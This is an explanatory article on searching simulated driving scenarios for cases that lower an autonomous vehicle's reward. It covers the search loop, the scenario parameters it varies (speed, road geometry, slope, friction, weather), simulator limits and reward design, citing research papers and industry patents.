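# Searching for simulated driving scenarios that lower an autonomous vehicle's reward

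## What it means to search for a scenario that lowers the reward

Searching for reward-lowering scenarios is a way of testing autonomous vehicles in simulation. Engineers run the vehicle's driving software in a simulated traffic situation and score how well it drives. They then change the situation and run it again, keeping the changes that lower the score. After enough repetitions, they usually have a set of situations that the software handles badly, some of which end in a collision. They can study these cases, add them to a test suite, or use them to retrain the vehicle's machine-learned components.

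Driving on public roads is a slow way to find the same cases. Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary traffic, so test vehicles must drive enormous distances to encounter them, and evidence from earlier miles may no longer apply after each software change. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) call traditional mileage validation infeasible because the driving environment and the driving task are so complex that a vehicle may encounter a "virtually infinite" number of scenarios.

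### The loop

The scenario data x specifies everything about the simulated situation: the road, the other road users and how they move, the weather, and physical coefficients such as tyre grip. A scenario parameter is a single adjustable quantity in x, such as a pedestrian's walking speed.

1. Choose scenario data x.
2. Run the driving system through that scenario in the simulator, from start to finish. One complete run is a rollout.
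3. Compute the reward R(x), a number that is high when the vehicle drove well.
4. Use the rewards collected so far to choose a new x, and return to step 2.

The driving system stays fixed throughout, so a fall in the reward has to come from the scenario. (Training works the other way round: engineers change the driving system to push the reward up.) In mathematical notation, the target of the search is

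x* = argmin R(x), over all x in X

where X is the set of allowed scenarios and "argmin" means the x at which R(x) is smallest. Nobody expects to reach the true minimum. In practice engineers stop when they run out of computing budget and keep the lowest rewards they have found.

In an invented example, a pedestrian steps off the kerb when the vehicle is 40 metres away. Her walking speed is the only parameter, and the reward is the smallest gap in metres between her and the vehicle. At 1.0 metre per second, the vehicle stops 6 metres short of her. At 1.5, the gap is only 2 metres, so a search for lower rewards would try a higher speed. At 1.9, the vehicle hits her. At 2.8, she clears the lane before the vehicle arrives and the gap is 5 metres, so a tester who tried only a slow walker and a fast one would have missed the collision.

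Someone has to decide what X includes. Zhang and colleagues use the term logical scenario for a description that gives each parameter a range, and a search typically picks values within such ranges. The outer limit is the operational design domain, the conditions the system was designed to operate in. If another road user misbehaves to a tolerable degree and the vehicle fails to cope, they count this as an insufficiency of the driving system. They count misbehaviour outside the domain as an exit from it. They know of no method that defines such a domain completely, so its border is vague. Two teams with the same simulator and driving system could therefore define X differently and report different worst cases.

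A failure is a rollout that breaks a stated safety requirement, such as not colliding. A low reward doesn't always indicate a failure, because the reward may drop merely because the vehicle braked harshly. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) ask the tester to design the score so that it falls below a threshold ε if and only if the system violates the requirement.

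Their survey calls this score a cost, but it is low when the system is in danger, so it behaves like R(x). The word "reward" can also be ambiguous, because a trained agent that does the searching has a reward of its own. The simplest choice for that reward is the negative of the robot's reward, as Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug* points out for robots in general. The searching agent then raises its own reward by lowering the driving system's reward.

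### Why random sampling is too slow

The obvious alternative is to draw scenarios at random and wait. Suppose a fraction p of the scenarios in some model of traffic leads to a failure. One random rollout misses with probability 1 − p, and N independent rollouts all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that figure must be no more than 0.05, which gives

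N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If one scenario in 100,000 causes a failure, N comes to 299,572, or roughly 300,000 rollouts. At 30 seconds of computing each, that is 2,500 hours, or about 104 days on one machine, and on average it yields three failures. Running many machines in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the total computation. A new software version starts the count again.

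Trying every combination on a grid is no better, since ten values for each of six parameters already require a million rollouts. AST Toolbox's developers write that grid searches perform poorly on any non-trivial problem. Their software package is for adaptive stress testing, a method that uses reinforcement learning to look for the most probable failure. The number of parameters also grows quickly when the tester controls a road user's movements moment by moment. Ten seconds of driving at ten steps per second, with one number for steering and one for acceleration at each step, requires 200 parameters for a single car.

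A guided search can do better than random sampling because it learns from near misses. In the pedestrian example, the gaps of 6 and 2 metres showed which direction to search before any collision had happened. How much this helps depends on the reward. If R(x) were 1 for every safe rollout and 0 for every collision, the search would have no trend to follow until it found a failure, and until then it would do about as well as random sampling.

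One advantage of random sampling is that it can put an upper bound on the failure rate. If 300,000 random rollouts produce no failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate under that model of traffic is below about one in 100,000. The same number of rollouts from a guided search doesn't support that claim, because the search doesn't pick scenarios at their natural frequency. For the same reason, the share of failures among a search's rollouts doesn't estimate how often the vehicle would crash.

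### Closed-loop simulation

A rollout is only informative if the driving system's actions affect what happens next. In closed-loop simulation, the driving system receives the current state of the simulated world at each step and chooses its steering, throttle and braking, and the simulator computes the next state from that choice. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with open-loop operation, in which a driving model produces one fixed trajectory from an initial observation and gets no further feedback. Replaying a recording has a similar weakness as a test. The software may brake too late, but the recorded vehicle still follows its original path, so no collision results.

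Even when the driving system is simulated in closed loop, the surrounding traffic may not react to it. Rahmani and colleagues note that popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically move other vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recorded trajectories. *Scenario Dreamer* (Rowe, 2025) likewise describes current simulators as constrained by their reliance on prerecorded driving logs. This matters because a search will exploit whatever lowers the reward. If a change to the scenario makes the driving system brake early, a replayed car behind it may continue along its recorded path and hit it. The reward then drops sharply and the search records a success, even though a real driver might have avoided the collision. *SEAL* (2024) raises a related objection to two earlier scenario generators, CAT and GOOSE, whose adversarial road users do not react to the vehicle under test and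 often aim for simple collisions.

### The black-box assumption

Most of this work treats the driving system as a black box. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. White-box methods use the system's internals and can sometimes prove that no failure exists, but they often scale poorly to large problems. For example, engineers can formally verify properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this.

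By comparison, a black-box search needs only a way to submit x and read back R(x). The same search code can therefore test a hand-written controller, a neural network, or a later version of either. If the search finds no failures, confidence in the system rises with the number of scenarios tried, but this doesn't prove that X contains none.

*AdvSim* (Wang, 2021), for example, perturbs the trajectory of another vehicle and simulates the point cloud that the autonomous vehicle's lidar (a laser scanner) would record. It runs the full driving software on this point cloud and measures the cost of the path that the software plans. A black-box optimiser then uses that cost to propose the next perturbation. According to the paper, most earlier work tested only the motion planner and gave it the true positions of everyone in the scene. Such tests leave out cases in which a parked truck hides a road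 user, or in which the software detects a car correctly but predicts its path wrongly.

A black box does not provide the derivative of the reward, which would be the most useful missing information because it shows which small change to the continuous parameters lowers R(x) fastest. Computing it means applying the chain rule backwards through the whole rollout, from the reward through the vehicle's path, each step of the physics, each control command, and perception to x. The calculation fails if any part lacks a usable derivative, and a typical driving system has several such parts. Planning code is full of branches (brake if the gap is below some value, otherwise continue). An object detector either reports a pedestrian or does not. The number of lanes is a whole number. Many simulators are compiled programs that return a result but no derivatives. *SEAL* notes that earlier gradient-based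 generators needed access to the vehicle dynamics.

One can estimate a derivative by changing each parameter slightly and rerunning the simulator, but with 200 parameters this takes 200 extra rollouts per search step. The estimate is also misleading near a jump in the reward. If the vehicle brakes for a pedestrian moving at 1.88 metres per second and swerves for one moving at 1.90, the slope between those two points is a poor guide to what happens at 1.95.

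Researchers are building simulators and driving agents that are differentiable from end to end, and a gradient-based search may well be faster with them. However, a tester working with an existing product usually does not have a differentiable driving system.

### Three different questions

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks in searching for scenarios that lower the reward, and a method that suits one may do badly at another. They write f(x) for the course of events that follows from scenario x, ψ for the safety requirement, and p(x) for the scenario likelihood, meaning how probable x is under a model of the real environment.

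Falsification is the search for any x such that f(x) violates ψ. One counterexample is enough, however strange. This is the natural use of the argmin formula, and it is useful for exposing failure modes that nobody had thought of.

Most-likely failure analysis looks for the x that maximises p(x) among the scenarios that violate ψ. Suppose, in another invented example, that a driving system fails in two cases. In one, a pedestrian sprints across a motorway at night, with likelihood one in a billion. In the other, a pedestrian walks briskly across a wet street, with likelihood one in 100,000. The motorway case may well produce the lower reward because the impact is faster, and a search that minimises R(x) alone would then select it. The wet-street case is more useful to an engineer deciding what to repair first. The survey gives a score to minimise that can be used both to find failures and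 to favour the more likely ones. While a scenario is still safe, the score is the ordinary cost, which guides the search towards more dangerous scenarios. Once a scenario violates the requirement, the score becomes −p(x), so more probable failures score lower.

Failure probability estimation is the task of estimating P_fail, the probability that a scenario drawn from p(x) violates ψ. Finding a single failing x is not enough, because P_fail adds up the probabilities of all failing scenarios. In the example, the wet street contributes ten thousand times as much to P_fail as the sprinter. Regulators and certifiers care most about P_fail, and estimating it requires its own sampling methods.

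Both likelihood-based tasks depend on p(x), which has to come from expert judgement or data. Falsification does not need p(x), so it is the easiest of the tasks to set up, but its results do not show how much the failures it finds matter on the road.

### Aviation, and Zoox's patent

Engineers applied this kind of testing to aircraft collision-avoidance systems before cars. In the version of the aircraft safety requirement that Corso and colleagues give, citing work from 2012, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

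The robotaxi company Zoox holds a patent that describes almost exactly the loop above for road vehicles. Patent Leaderboard's page on one of the inventors, *Andreas Pasternak*, lists US patent 11,891,088 under the title "Adversarial agent controls generation and problematic scenario forecasting". Zoox filed it on June 14, 2021, and received the grant on February 6, 2024, according to Justia's *Patents by Inventor Ruikun Yu*. The abstract describes two uses for the reward from a machine learning technique such as reinforcement learning.

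One way to lower the reward is to train an adversarial agent. A component that controls an agent's motion in the simulation learns to reduce the reward, possibly under constraints or in balance with other goals. The trained controller can respond to what the vehicle does, and engineers can place it in many scenarios. The other way is to alter the scenario data itself so that the reward falls, "allowing the discovery of difficult scenarios and/or prospective events". This produces a particular scenario that engineers can store and run again after each software update. The abstract does not name an optimisation method or list which parts of the scenario data may change, and the grant of a patent is no evidence of how many failures the method finds.

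A patent abstract on USPTO.report describes a different score. A neural network chooses actions for an agent near the vehicle, including actions that cause the vehicle's perception system to misperceive the agent. The reward for each action comes from comparing the distance between the agent and the vehicle at two moments. A designer has to write this reward specifically for the attacker, whereas Zoox's formulation reuses an existing reward.

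Zoox staff have also applied the loop to an input unrelated to other traffic. In *Scenario Fuzzer*, Hu, de Nicola and colleagues generate hostile teleoperation commands, the instructions a remote operator sends to a vehicle, and optimise them in simulation to expose weaknesses in the vehicle's controllers. According to The Robot Report, Zoox's engineers still need to examine any simulated scenario in which the system failed and decide whether it is relevant.

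## What can be changed in a scenario: speeds, road shape, slope and friction

Almost any number in the scenario data can serve as a parameter, but each extra one enlarges the space that the search has to cover. Testers therefore look for what Zhang and colleagues call influential factors, which are quantities, such as the angle of the sun or the friction of the road, that may affect at least one function of the driving system. The table lists the usual groups. Its ranges are rough engineering values for public roads, and a tester would narrow them to the system's operational design domain.

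| Parameter group | Common encoding | Rough range | Part of the driving system under most strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other road users | Start position, speed, start rule, list of manoeuvres | Pedestrians 0.5–3 m/s; cars from standstill to somewhat above the limit | Prediction and planning |
| Road layout | Points joined by a smooth curve, or curvature along the road | Radius of about 10 m at a city corner, over 1,000 m on a motorway | Lane detection and steering |
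| Grade | Height at each point, or slope per segment | ±6% on main roads, 15% or more on steep city streets | Speed control and distance estimation |
| Bank | Sideways slope per segment | −4% to +8% | Steering |
| Friction coefficient μ | One number per road or per patch | 0.7–0.9 dry asphalt, 0.4–0.6 wet, 0.2–0.3 packed snow, about 0.1 ice | Emergency braking and stability |
| Weather and light | Sun angle, cloud, rain rate, fog density | Clear noon to night, fog or heavy rain | Cameras, lidar and object detection |

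### Speed, start position and timing

A pedestrian or another car needs a start position, a speed and a rule for when to start moving. Engineers usually give a car's position as a distance along its lane plus a sideways offset, so that any value in the allowed range puts the car on the road. With map coordinates, many random changes would put it off the road.

A start rule based on time can make a dangerous scenario harmless when the search changes another parameter. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 4 seconds into the rollout, just in time to meet a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second. If the search raises the vehicle's speed to 15 metres per second, the vehicle has already passed when she steps out. A rule based on distance ("when the vehicle is 40 metres away") keeps her movement roughly timed to the vehicle's approach as the search changes other parameters.

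These parameters mainly strain prediction and planning. When a slower car cuts in at a distance d and holds its speed, the vehicle behind must lose the speed difference Δv within that gap, which takes a deceleration of

a = Δv² / (2d)

With a speed difference of 10 metres per second and a gap of 15 metres, a is 3.3 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking. If the software takes half a second to recognise the cut-in, the gap shrinks by 5 metres and a rises to 5.0 m/s². With a starting gap of 8 metres, the same delay raises a from 6.3 to 16.7 m/s², which no ordinary car can achieve. A few metres of starting gap can therefore determine whether the car can still brake in time after a slow reaction.

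A road user that changes its behaviour during the rollout needs a longer encoding, typically a list of manoeuvres with a speed for each. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) perturbs the manoeuvres of surrounding traffic in this way. It uses a genetic algorithm, which builds new candidates from the best earlier ones, to minimise a measure of the autonomous vehicle's safety along its projected path.

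A generator can change the tested car's starting state. Most generators instead change the car's surroundings until it misbehaves, and discard the surroundings in which it drives well. Biagiola and Tonella (2023) argue in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* that the discarded cases may still contain conditions in which the car would fail. Their generator, GenBo, keeps the road fixed and changes the car's position, speed and orientation. A tester still has to check whether the driving system could reach such a state by its own driving.

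From some start states, no driver could avoid an incident. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) therefore tests only critical situations for which a feasible safe policy exists, so that any incident can be attributed to the autopilot. It evaluates four learned autopilots, Transfuser, InterFuser, MILE and LMDriver, and compares them with four modular ones.

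### Road layout

Most road generators describe a road's centre line with a short list of numbers. In the simplest case, the numbers are coordinates of points on a map, which the software joins with a smooth curve. The list is easy to read, but moving one point by a few metres can create an unrealistic bend.

Another option is to store the curvature κ, which is one divided by the curve's radius. Over a short length Δs, the road's heading changes by

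Δθ = κ · Δs

so 10 metres of road with a radius of 50 metres turn the heading by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. The generator adds up these turns to draw the road. A cap on κ now rules out sharp bends directly, but it doesn't stop the road from crossing itself, since a constant radius of 50 metres closes into a full circle after 314 metres. Blattner, Birchler and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding*, put the share of valid roads from Frenetic, an earlier generator that uses curvature, at about 50%. The other half wasted the search's time.

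*Automatically Testing Self-Driving Cars with Search-based Procedural Content Generation* (Gambi, Müller and Fraser, 2019) presents AsFault, an early system of this kind. AsFault combines procedural content generation, a video game technique in which algorithms rather than artists produce roads and landscapes, with a search for roads on which the car leaves its lane. In tests of lane keeping in two driving systems, it was more efficient than random generation and caused up to two times more lane departures. Even the largest increase is modest compared with what a guided search could achieve when failures are very rare.

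Marc Müller's master's thesis, *Evolutionary Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), describes the same approach in more detail. Müller represents a test as a network of roads made of segments. His genetic algorithm joins or merges the roads of two existing tests and sometimes replaces a segment. Networks with intersections revealed more failures than single roads. He allowed only flat roads of fixed width with one lane on each side to keep the search manageable, and left varying height, lane width and obstacles to future work.

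Research groups later compared road generators at an annual competition, part of the workshop on Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT). *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) reports on the fourth edition, which had three entrants. Each tool produced a list of points on a flat map of 200 by 200 metres, and the organisers' software joined them with cubic splines to form a road. A valid road had to stay on the map, avoid overly sharp turns and not cross itself. A failure occurred when the car left the right-hand lane on a valid road.

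The tools tested two lane-keeping agents in the BeamNG.tech simulator. BeamNG.AI, the simulator's built-in rule-based driver, had a speed limit of 70 km/h. Dave-2, a neural network, had a limit of 25 km/h and a much stricter tolerance for leaving the lane (0.10, compared with 0.85 for BeamNG.AI). Each tool had six three-hour runs per agent. The table gives averages over the runs.

| Tool | BeamNG.AI: roads tested | Failures | Diversity | Dave-2: roads tested | Failures | Diversity |
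|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 311.8 | 41.2 | 0.29 | 204.2 | 16.8 | 0.54 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 342.8 | 48.8 | 0.30 | 231.5 | 2.3 | 0.18 |
| OptAngle | 366.3 | 167.2 | 0.20 | 242.5 | 3.0 | 0.07 |

The tools differ largely in how they encode a road. OptAngle stores the relative angles between segments of fixed length. AmbieGenVAE searches the latent space of a neural network trained on valid and varied roads. CRAG first lists high-level combinations of road features and then samples exact shapes for each one. At least 96% of the roads each tool generated were valid, so Frenetic's problem of wasting effort on invalid roads seems solved on flat maps.

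The competition ranked tools by the diversity of the failures they caused. OptAngle made BeamNG.AI fail on nearly half of the roads it generated, but it came last because the failures were similar. CRAG won with a combined score of 0.41, mostly because of its results on Dave-2.

The two agents probably fail for different reasons. At 25 km/h, even a bend with a radius of 20 metres requires a friction coefficient of only about 0.25, which a dry road easily provides, so Dave-2 more likely leaves the road because its network steers badly than because its tyres slide. At 70 km/h, a bend with a radius of 50 metres requires 0.77, and an agent that fails to slow down may well slide. The repair needed after a low reward on a twisty road can therefore be quite different depending on the speed.

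More recent editions have moved away from generating roads. *SBFT Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) called for tools that select from existing road tests, and received one entry. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) called for tools that order existing tests to reveal failures early, using 32,580 roads from earlier generators. It also received one entry, which had an average score of 0.79 on a measure of how early failures appear, against 0.50 for a random order. But the tool ordered only 5,941 of 41,600 test suites and crashed or quit on the rest, so the average covers a small and possibly favourable sample. The organisers say future editions will add environmental factors and obstacles such as trees and buildings.

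### Slope and grip

Flat roads leave out some simple and powerful physics. A braking vehicle has kinetic energy ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. Friction removes energy at a rate of μmg per metre, where g is 9.81 m/s². On a slope, gravity adds or removes roughly Gmg per metre, where G is the grade as a fraction, positive uphill. The vehicle stops when the energy runs out, which gives a braking distance of about

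d = v² / (2g(μ + G))

The mass cancels, as long as the brakes are strong enough to use all the grip of the tyres. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the distances are:

| | Level road | 8% downhill |
|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt, μ = 0.7 | 29 m | 33 m |
| Packed snow, μ = 0.3 | 68 m | 93 m |

The hill adds about 4 metres to the stopping distance on dry asphalt and about 25 metres on snow, where the friction coefficient μ is lower and the slope G cancels a larger share of it. If μ + G reaches zero, as on a 10% descent with ice at μ = 0.1, the vehicle doesn't stop.

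Compared with the dry level road, snow alone adds 39 metres to the braking distance and the hill alone adds 4, but together they add 64, not the 43 that those figures suggest. If a stationary truck is 75 metres ahead when the vehicle starts to brake, the vehicle stops in time on level snow and on a dry hill, but on a snowy hill it hits the truck at nearly 9 metres per second. A tester who varies one parameter at a time will miss this collision, so a search has to vary both together. It should also vary speed, since doubling the speed quadruples every distance in the table.

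The formula assumes that braking starts instantly. A delay of half a second adds another 10 metres at this speed. It also assumes full use of the grip, but the driving system can't read μ from a sensor and has to estimate or assume it. If a planner assumes μ is 0.7 on a level road where it is really 0.3, the car starts braking 29 metres before the obstacle and reaches it at 15 metres per second.

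The simplest encoding uses a single friction coefficient, μ, for the whole road. Engineers can also assign a value to each patch of road or to each wheel. If the left wheels brake on ice and the right wheels on asphalt, the car starts to rotate, and the stability control has to correct this. Other vehicle-motion coefficients include the height of the centre of gravity, the stiffness of the tyres and the delay of the brakes. These change with load and wear, so a car may handle differently with four passengers and luggage than it did empty, when its driving system was tuned.

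Slope can also cause perception errors. Some systems treat the ground as flat and estimate an object's distance from where it meets the ground in the camera image. If the camera is 1.5 metres up and the road ahead climbs 1% relative to the ground under the car, the feet of a pedestrian 50 metres away are half a metre above the assumed flat ground. The system would place her at 75 metres, and the planner would overestimate the available distance by 25 metres.

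### Bank

In a curve, the tyres have to push the vehicle sideways. A bank that leans into the curve does some of this work, and a bank that leans outwards makes it harder. For a curve of radius r and a bank of e (the sideways slope as a fraction), the side friction that the tyres must supply is

f = (v²/(gr) − e) / (1 + e·v²/(gr))

The term v²/(gr) is the sideways acceleration divided by g. At 20 metres per second in a curve of radius 100 metres, it is 0.41, and f is about 0.34 with a bank of +0.06 and 0.46 with a bank of −0.04. On a wet road with μ = 0.4, the vehicle therefore stays on the curve with the first bank but slides out of the curve with the second, although the two look almost the same on a flat map. The highest speed at which the tyres hold on that surface is about 21.5 metres per second with the first bank and 18.6 with the second.

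Braking in the curve makes matters worse because the tyres must use the same grip for stopping and turning. To a good approximation, the squares of the braking and turning demands can't add up to more than μ². With μ = 0.5, a vehicle in the well-banked curve has about 0.37 left for braking. In the badly banked curve it has about 0.2, so an emergency stop takes nearly twice the distance. This combination can be found by varying the bank, the friction and an obstacle just past the bend. If a search varied only obstacles, its users would probably conclude that the bend is safe.

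### Simulators in which friction does nothing

None of this appears in a rollout unless the simulator models it. Many fast simulators move each vehicle with the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that the wheels roll exactly where they point. With heading θ, steering angle δ, wheelbase L and commanded acceleration a, the vehicle moves according to

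d(east)/dt = v cos θ
d(north)/dt = v sin θ
dθ/dt = (v/L) tan δ
dv/dt = a

The equations don't include μ, G or e. In this model, a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase and a steering angle of 1.6 degrees will follow the 100-metre curve at any speed. At 40 metres per second, a real car would need a sideways acceleration of 1.6 g, which ordinary road tyres can't supply. The model is reasonable at low speed and in gentle bends, where real tyres barely slip.

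If a simulator ignores friction and slope, adding them to the scenario data won't change the reward. The search then wastes rollouts on parameters that have no effect. Worse, someone may take the constant reward as proof that the driving system copes well with ice. A tester can check for this by braking from 20 metres per second with the friction coefficient μ at 0.7 and then at 0.1. The stopping distance should grow from about 29 to about 204 metres.

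The simulator can easily restore some of the effect by capping the deceleration at g(μ + G) and refusing curves that need more side friction than μ. This gives plausible stopping distances, but the car still never skids or spins. To simulate either, the simulator has to calculate the force at each tyre from how far it slips. BeamNG.tech goes further, with a custom soft-body physics engine that models a vehicle as a flexible structure instead of one rigid block. *BeamNG.tech Technical Paper*, by its developers Maul, Mueller and colleagues (2021), presents this engine as what sets the simulator apart from other driving platforms. The SBFT competition ran its tools in BeamNG.tech, which has detailed vehicle physics, but the tools could only draw roads on a flat map.

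### Obstacles off the road

*Adversarial Scene Generation for Virtual Validation of Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles* (Sender, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2022) includes a height map of the ground in its description of a scene, along with obstacles, weather, lighting and the vehicle's task. Its experiments use a flat plane, though slope seems the obvious parameter to vary for off-road driving, and the search chooses only where to place trees and bushes. The paper leaves uneven ground to future work.

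The test vehicle is a simulated Polaris MRZR, a light off-road buggy. A neural network labels each pixel of the camera image as drivable ground, obstacle or sky, and a path planner plots a route around the obstacles. To introduce a flaw, the researchers trained the network only on scenes with barberry bushes, although the test scenes also contain juniper trees. The resulting network mistakes shadows for obstacles.

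A reinforcement learning agent then places 8, 16 or 32 obstacles, which means up to 64 parameters. It tries to maximise a difficulty score, which amounts to minimising a reward with the opposite sign. The score is the sum of three terms:

- the square of the ratio between the length of the vehicle's route and that of the best possible route;
- a weighted average of how fast the vehicle turns, squared;
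- a small bonus for obstacles that the camera can see.

A vehicle that drives straight along the best route scores about 1. The researchers considered any scene that scored 3 or more worth a developer's attention.

Each experiment ran for 1,000 episodes of five steps, or about 5,000 rollouts, and took roughly eight hours on eight parallel simulators. The agent found 682 scenes that scored at least 3 with 8 obstacles, 126 with 16 obstacles and 477 with 32. At half the speed, with 8 obstacles, it found 305. In the worst scene, which scored 8.31, the route was at most 2.9 times as long as it needed to be. Many of the difficult scenes made the vehicle drive in a loop or go around almost all the obstacles.

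These results show that a search can handle dozens of position parameters, but they are weak evidence of how well it would do on a driving system without a planted flaw. Each experiment ran only once, so the differences between the counts may be chance. The flaw also wasn't the only cause of the loops. In one replay, the vehicle drove a full circle because the point it was steering towards had ended up to its left and it could only travel at constant speed. When the researchers reran a saved scene, the vehicle often behaved very differently, and they didn't know why, so a developer could hardly use these scenes as regression tests.

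### Weather and light

Sunlight would have been a powerful parameter in that experiment. A tree of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan(α), where α is the sun's angle above the horizon. A 5-metre tree casts a 5-metre shadow at 45 degrees and a 28-metre shadow at 10 degrees, so a network that avoids shadows would have far more to avoid in the evening, even if the trees stayed the same.

Simulators usually represent light by the sun's height and compass direction, and weather by adjustable levels of cloud, rain, fog and standing water. The sun's direction matters because a low sun can blind a camera that faces it. Fog reduces an object's contrast by a constant factor with each metre of distance. If contrast falls to 5% at 100 metres, a common definition of visibility, then about 22% remains at 50 metres. Whether the detector picks out a dark car at that contrast depends on its training.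 If it detects the car only at 50 metres, a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second can stop in time on dry asphalt, but not on packed snow, where it needs 68 metres to stop.

Real rain changes both how a road looks and how well tires grip it, but simulated rain may not. In CARLA, for instance, the weather settings change the camera images but not the physics, so a car brakes as well in heavy rain as in sunshine. A tester who wants a wet road has to lower the friction coefficient μ separately. If the search can set weather and friction independently, it may combine a dry-looking road with almost no grip, and someone then has to decide whether the scenario represents black ice or is unrealistic.

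### Waymo's World Model

All of these parameters are numbers that a programmer has made adjustable in advance. A generative simulator lets engineers change things that nobody has programmed. The robotaxi company Waymo announced one called the Waymo World Model in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos to generate interactive 3D scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data in the form that its vehicles record.

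Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can feed in driving actions, and the generated world responds to them. They can edit the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights, and the placement and behaviour of other road users. They can also describe the scene in words, for example to change the time of day or the weather, or to create an entirely new scene. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac, snow in a tropical city and a truck facing the wrong way across the road.

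A simulator that responds to driving actions is useful for a search because the tested vehicle may leave the originally recorded route when a scenario changes. Simulators that reconstruct a scene from recorded images have no images for the places the vehicle then reaches. According to Waymo, such reconstructions break down visually when the new route differs too much from the original, while its own model stays realistic because it generates what is missing.

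Layout edits fit the search loop fairly well, since a road user's position is still a number. Text prompts are harder to search because, while a tester can raise a rain slider from 40 to 45 and see whether the reward falls, there is no obvious next step after "light snow". The scenario data would also have to record the prompt and any random numbers the model used, or the same words might produce a different scene next time.

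It is also unclear how much a prompt changes the simulated physics. One demonstration shows the Golden Gate Bridge under light snow, and another shows a drive up a steep street. The announcement doesn't mention tyre grip and describes no control for setting μ or G. A snowy image is a fair test of the perception software, but it tests braking only if the simulated car also needs a longer distance to stop, as it would on real snow.

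The only published evidence is these videos and Waymo's description of them. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the company shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Useful measurements would include how closely the generated road follows the requested layout and how often the driving system reacts to a generated scene as it did to the real one.

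Google DeepMind presented Genie 4, a newer version of the underlying technology, on October 27, 2026, in a research preview for a small number of testers. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, users can change the weather or add people and objects by typing while the simulation runs, and a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before. Google DeepMind says that the model accurately simulates collisions and aerodynamics, but anyone searching over road grip would still need to compare simulated stopping distances with real ones.

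## The reward that the search tries to lower

A driving reward usually combines terms for progress towards the destination, collisions, leaving the road, traffic rules and comfort. The simulator evaluates these terms at every time step, often ten times a second, and adds them up to a step score r_t. The reward of the whole rollout is the sum of its step scores:

R(x) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where T is the number of steps. (Textbooks on reinforcement learning call the step score the reward and the sum the return.)

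*V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) compares three rewards of this kind. V-Max is an open framework for training driving systems by reinforcement learning on recorded traffic. Each reward in the table adds terms to the one above it. The results are averages over three training runs, and progress is the distance covered as a percentage of the human driver's distance in the recording.

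| Reward | Points per step | Collision rate | Progress | Comfortable rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −1 for a collision, −1 for leaving the road, −1 for running a red light | 2.2% | 79% | 57% |
| Navigation | Adds −0.6 for being off the route and +0.2 for moving forward along it | 1.8% | 165% | 50% |
| Behavior | Adds +0.5 for comfort, a speed term with weight 0.3, and −0.6 for speeding | 2.5% | 200% | 35% |

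The Behavior reward produced the least comfortable driving, although it gives more points for comfort than for speed. Charraut and colleagues suggest that comfort is hard to learn in this setting and that the incentive to drive fast overshadows it. A term's weight is evidently a poor guide to its influence, but logging each term separately would show a tester which one lowered the reward.

The researchers also checked the comfort term against recorded human drivers. Under the limits of nuPlan, an earlier driving benchmark, only 40% of the drives counted as comfortable. They traced this to unrealistic values for jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and removing jerk from the term raised the figure to 82%. With the original limits, a search for uncomfortable rides could have returned ordinary human driving. Scoring some recorded human drives before searching is an easy way to catch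 such errors.

### How a sum leads the search to traffic jams

Suppose a reward subtracts 1 point per second of delay and 20 points per near miss. In one scenario, the vehicle waits 30 seconds behind a parked van until the oncoming lane is clear, then passes safely. In another, a cyclist swerves and the vehicle misses him by 30 centimetres without losing any time. The wait scores −30 and the near miss −20, so the search keeps the van scenario and tries variations. Longer queues lower the reward further, so the search ends up returning traffic jams.

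A larger penalty for near misses helps only if it exceeds the largest possible penalty for delay, which is 120 points in a two-minute rollout. The tester can also remove delay from the reward, or count only the delay beyond that of a reference driver in the same scenario.

V-Max's Navigation reward has the same weakness. Its scenarios last 9 seconds at ten steps per second, and the first second replays the recording, which leaves 80 steps. A vehicle that moves forward at every step earns 80 × 0.2 = 16 points. One that crashes halfway earns 40 × 0.2 − 1 = 7, because a collision ends the rollout. One that waits at a red light throughout earns 0, so a search for low rewards would return the red light rather than the crash. Charraut and colleagues designed this reward for training, where it gave the best overall results of the three, but it would be a bad target for a search.

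This matters for Zoox's patent 11,891,088, whose abstract on Justia doesn't list the terms of the reward that the search lowers. Another Zoox patent, 11,801,864, in Justia's *Patents Assigned to Zoox, Inc*, describes simulating each action the vehicle could take and calculating costs for safety, progress and comfort. If a tester adds up costs like these and searches for the highest total, a slow trip can again score worse than a dangerous one.

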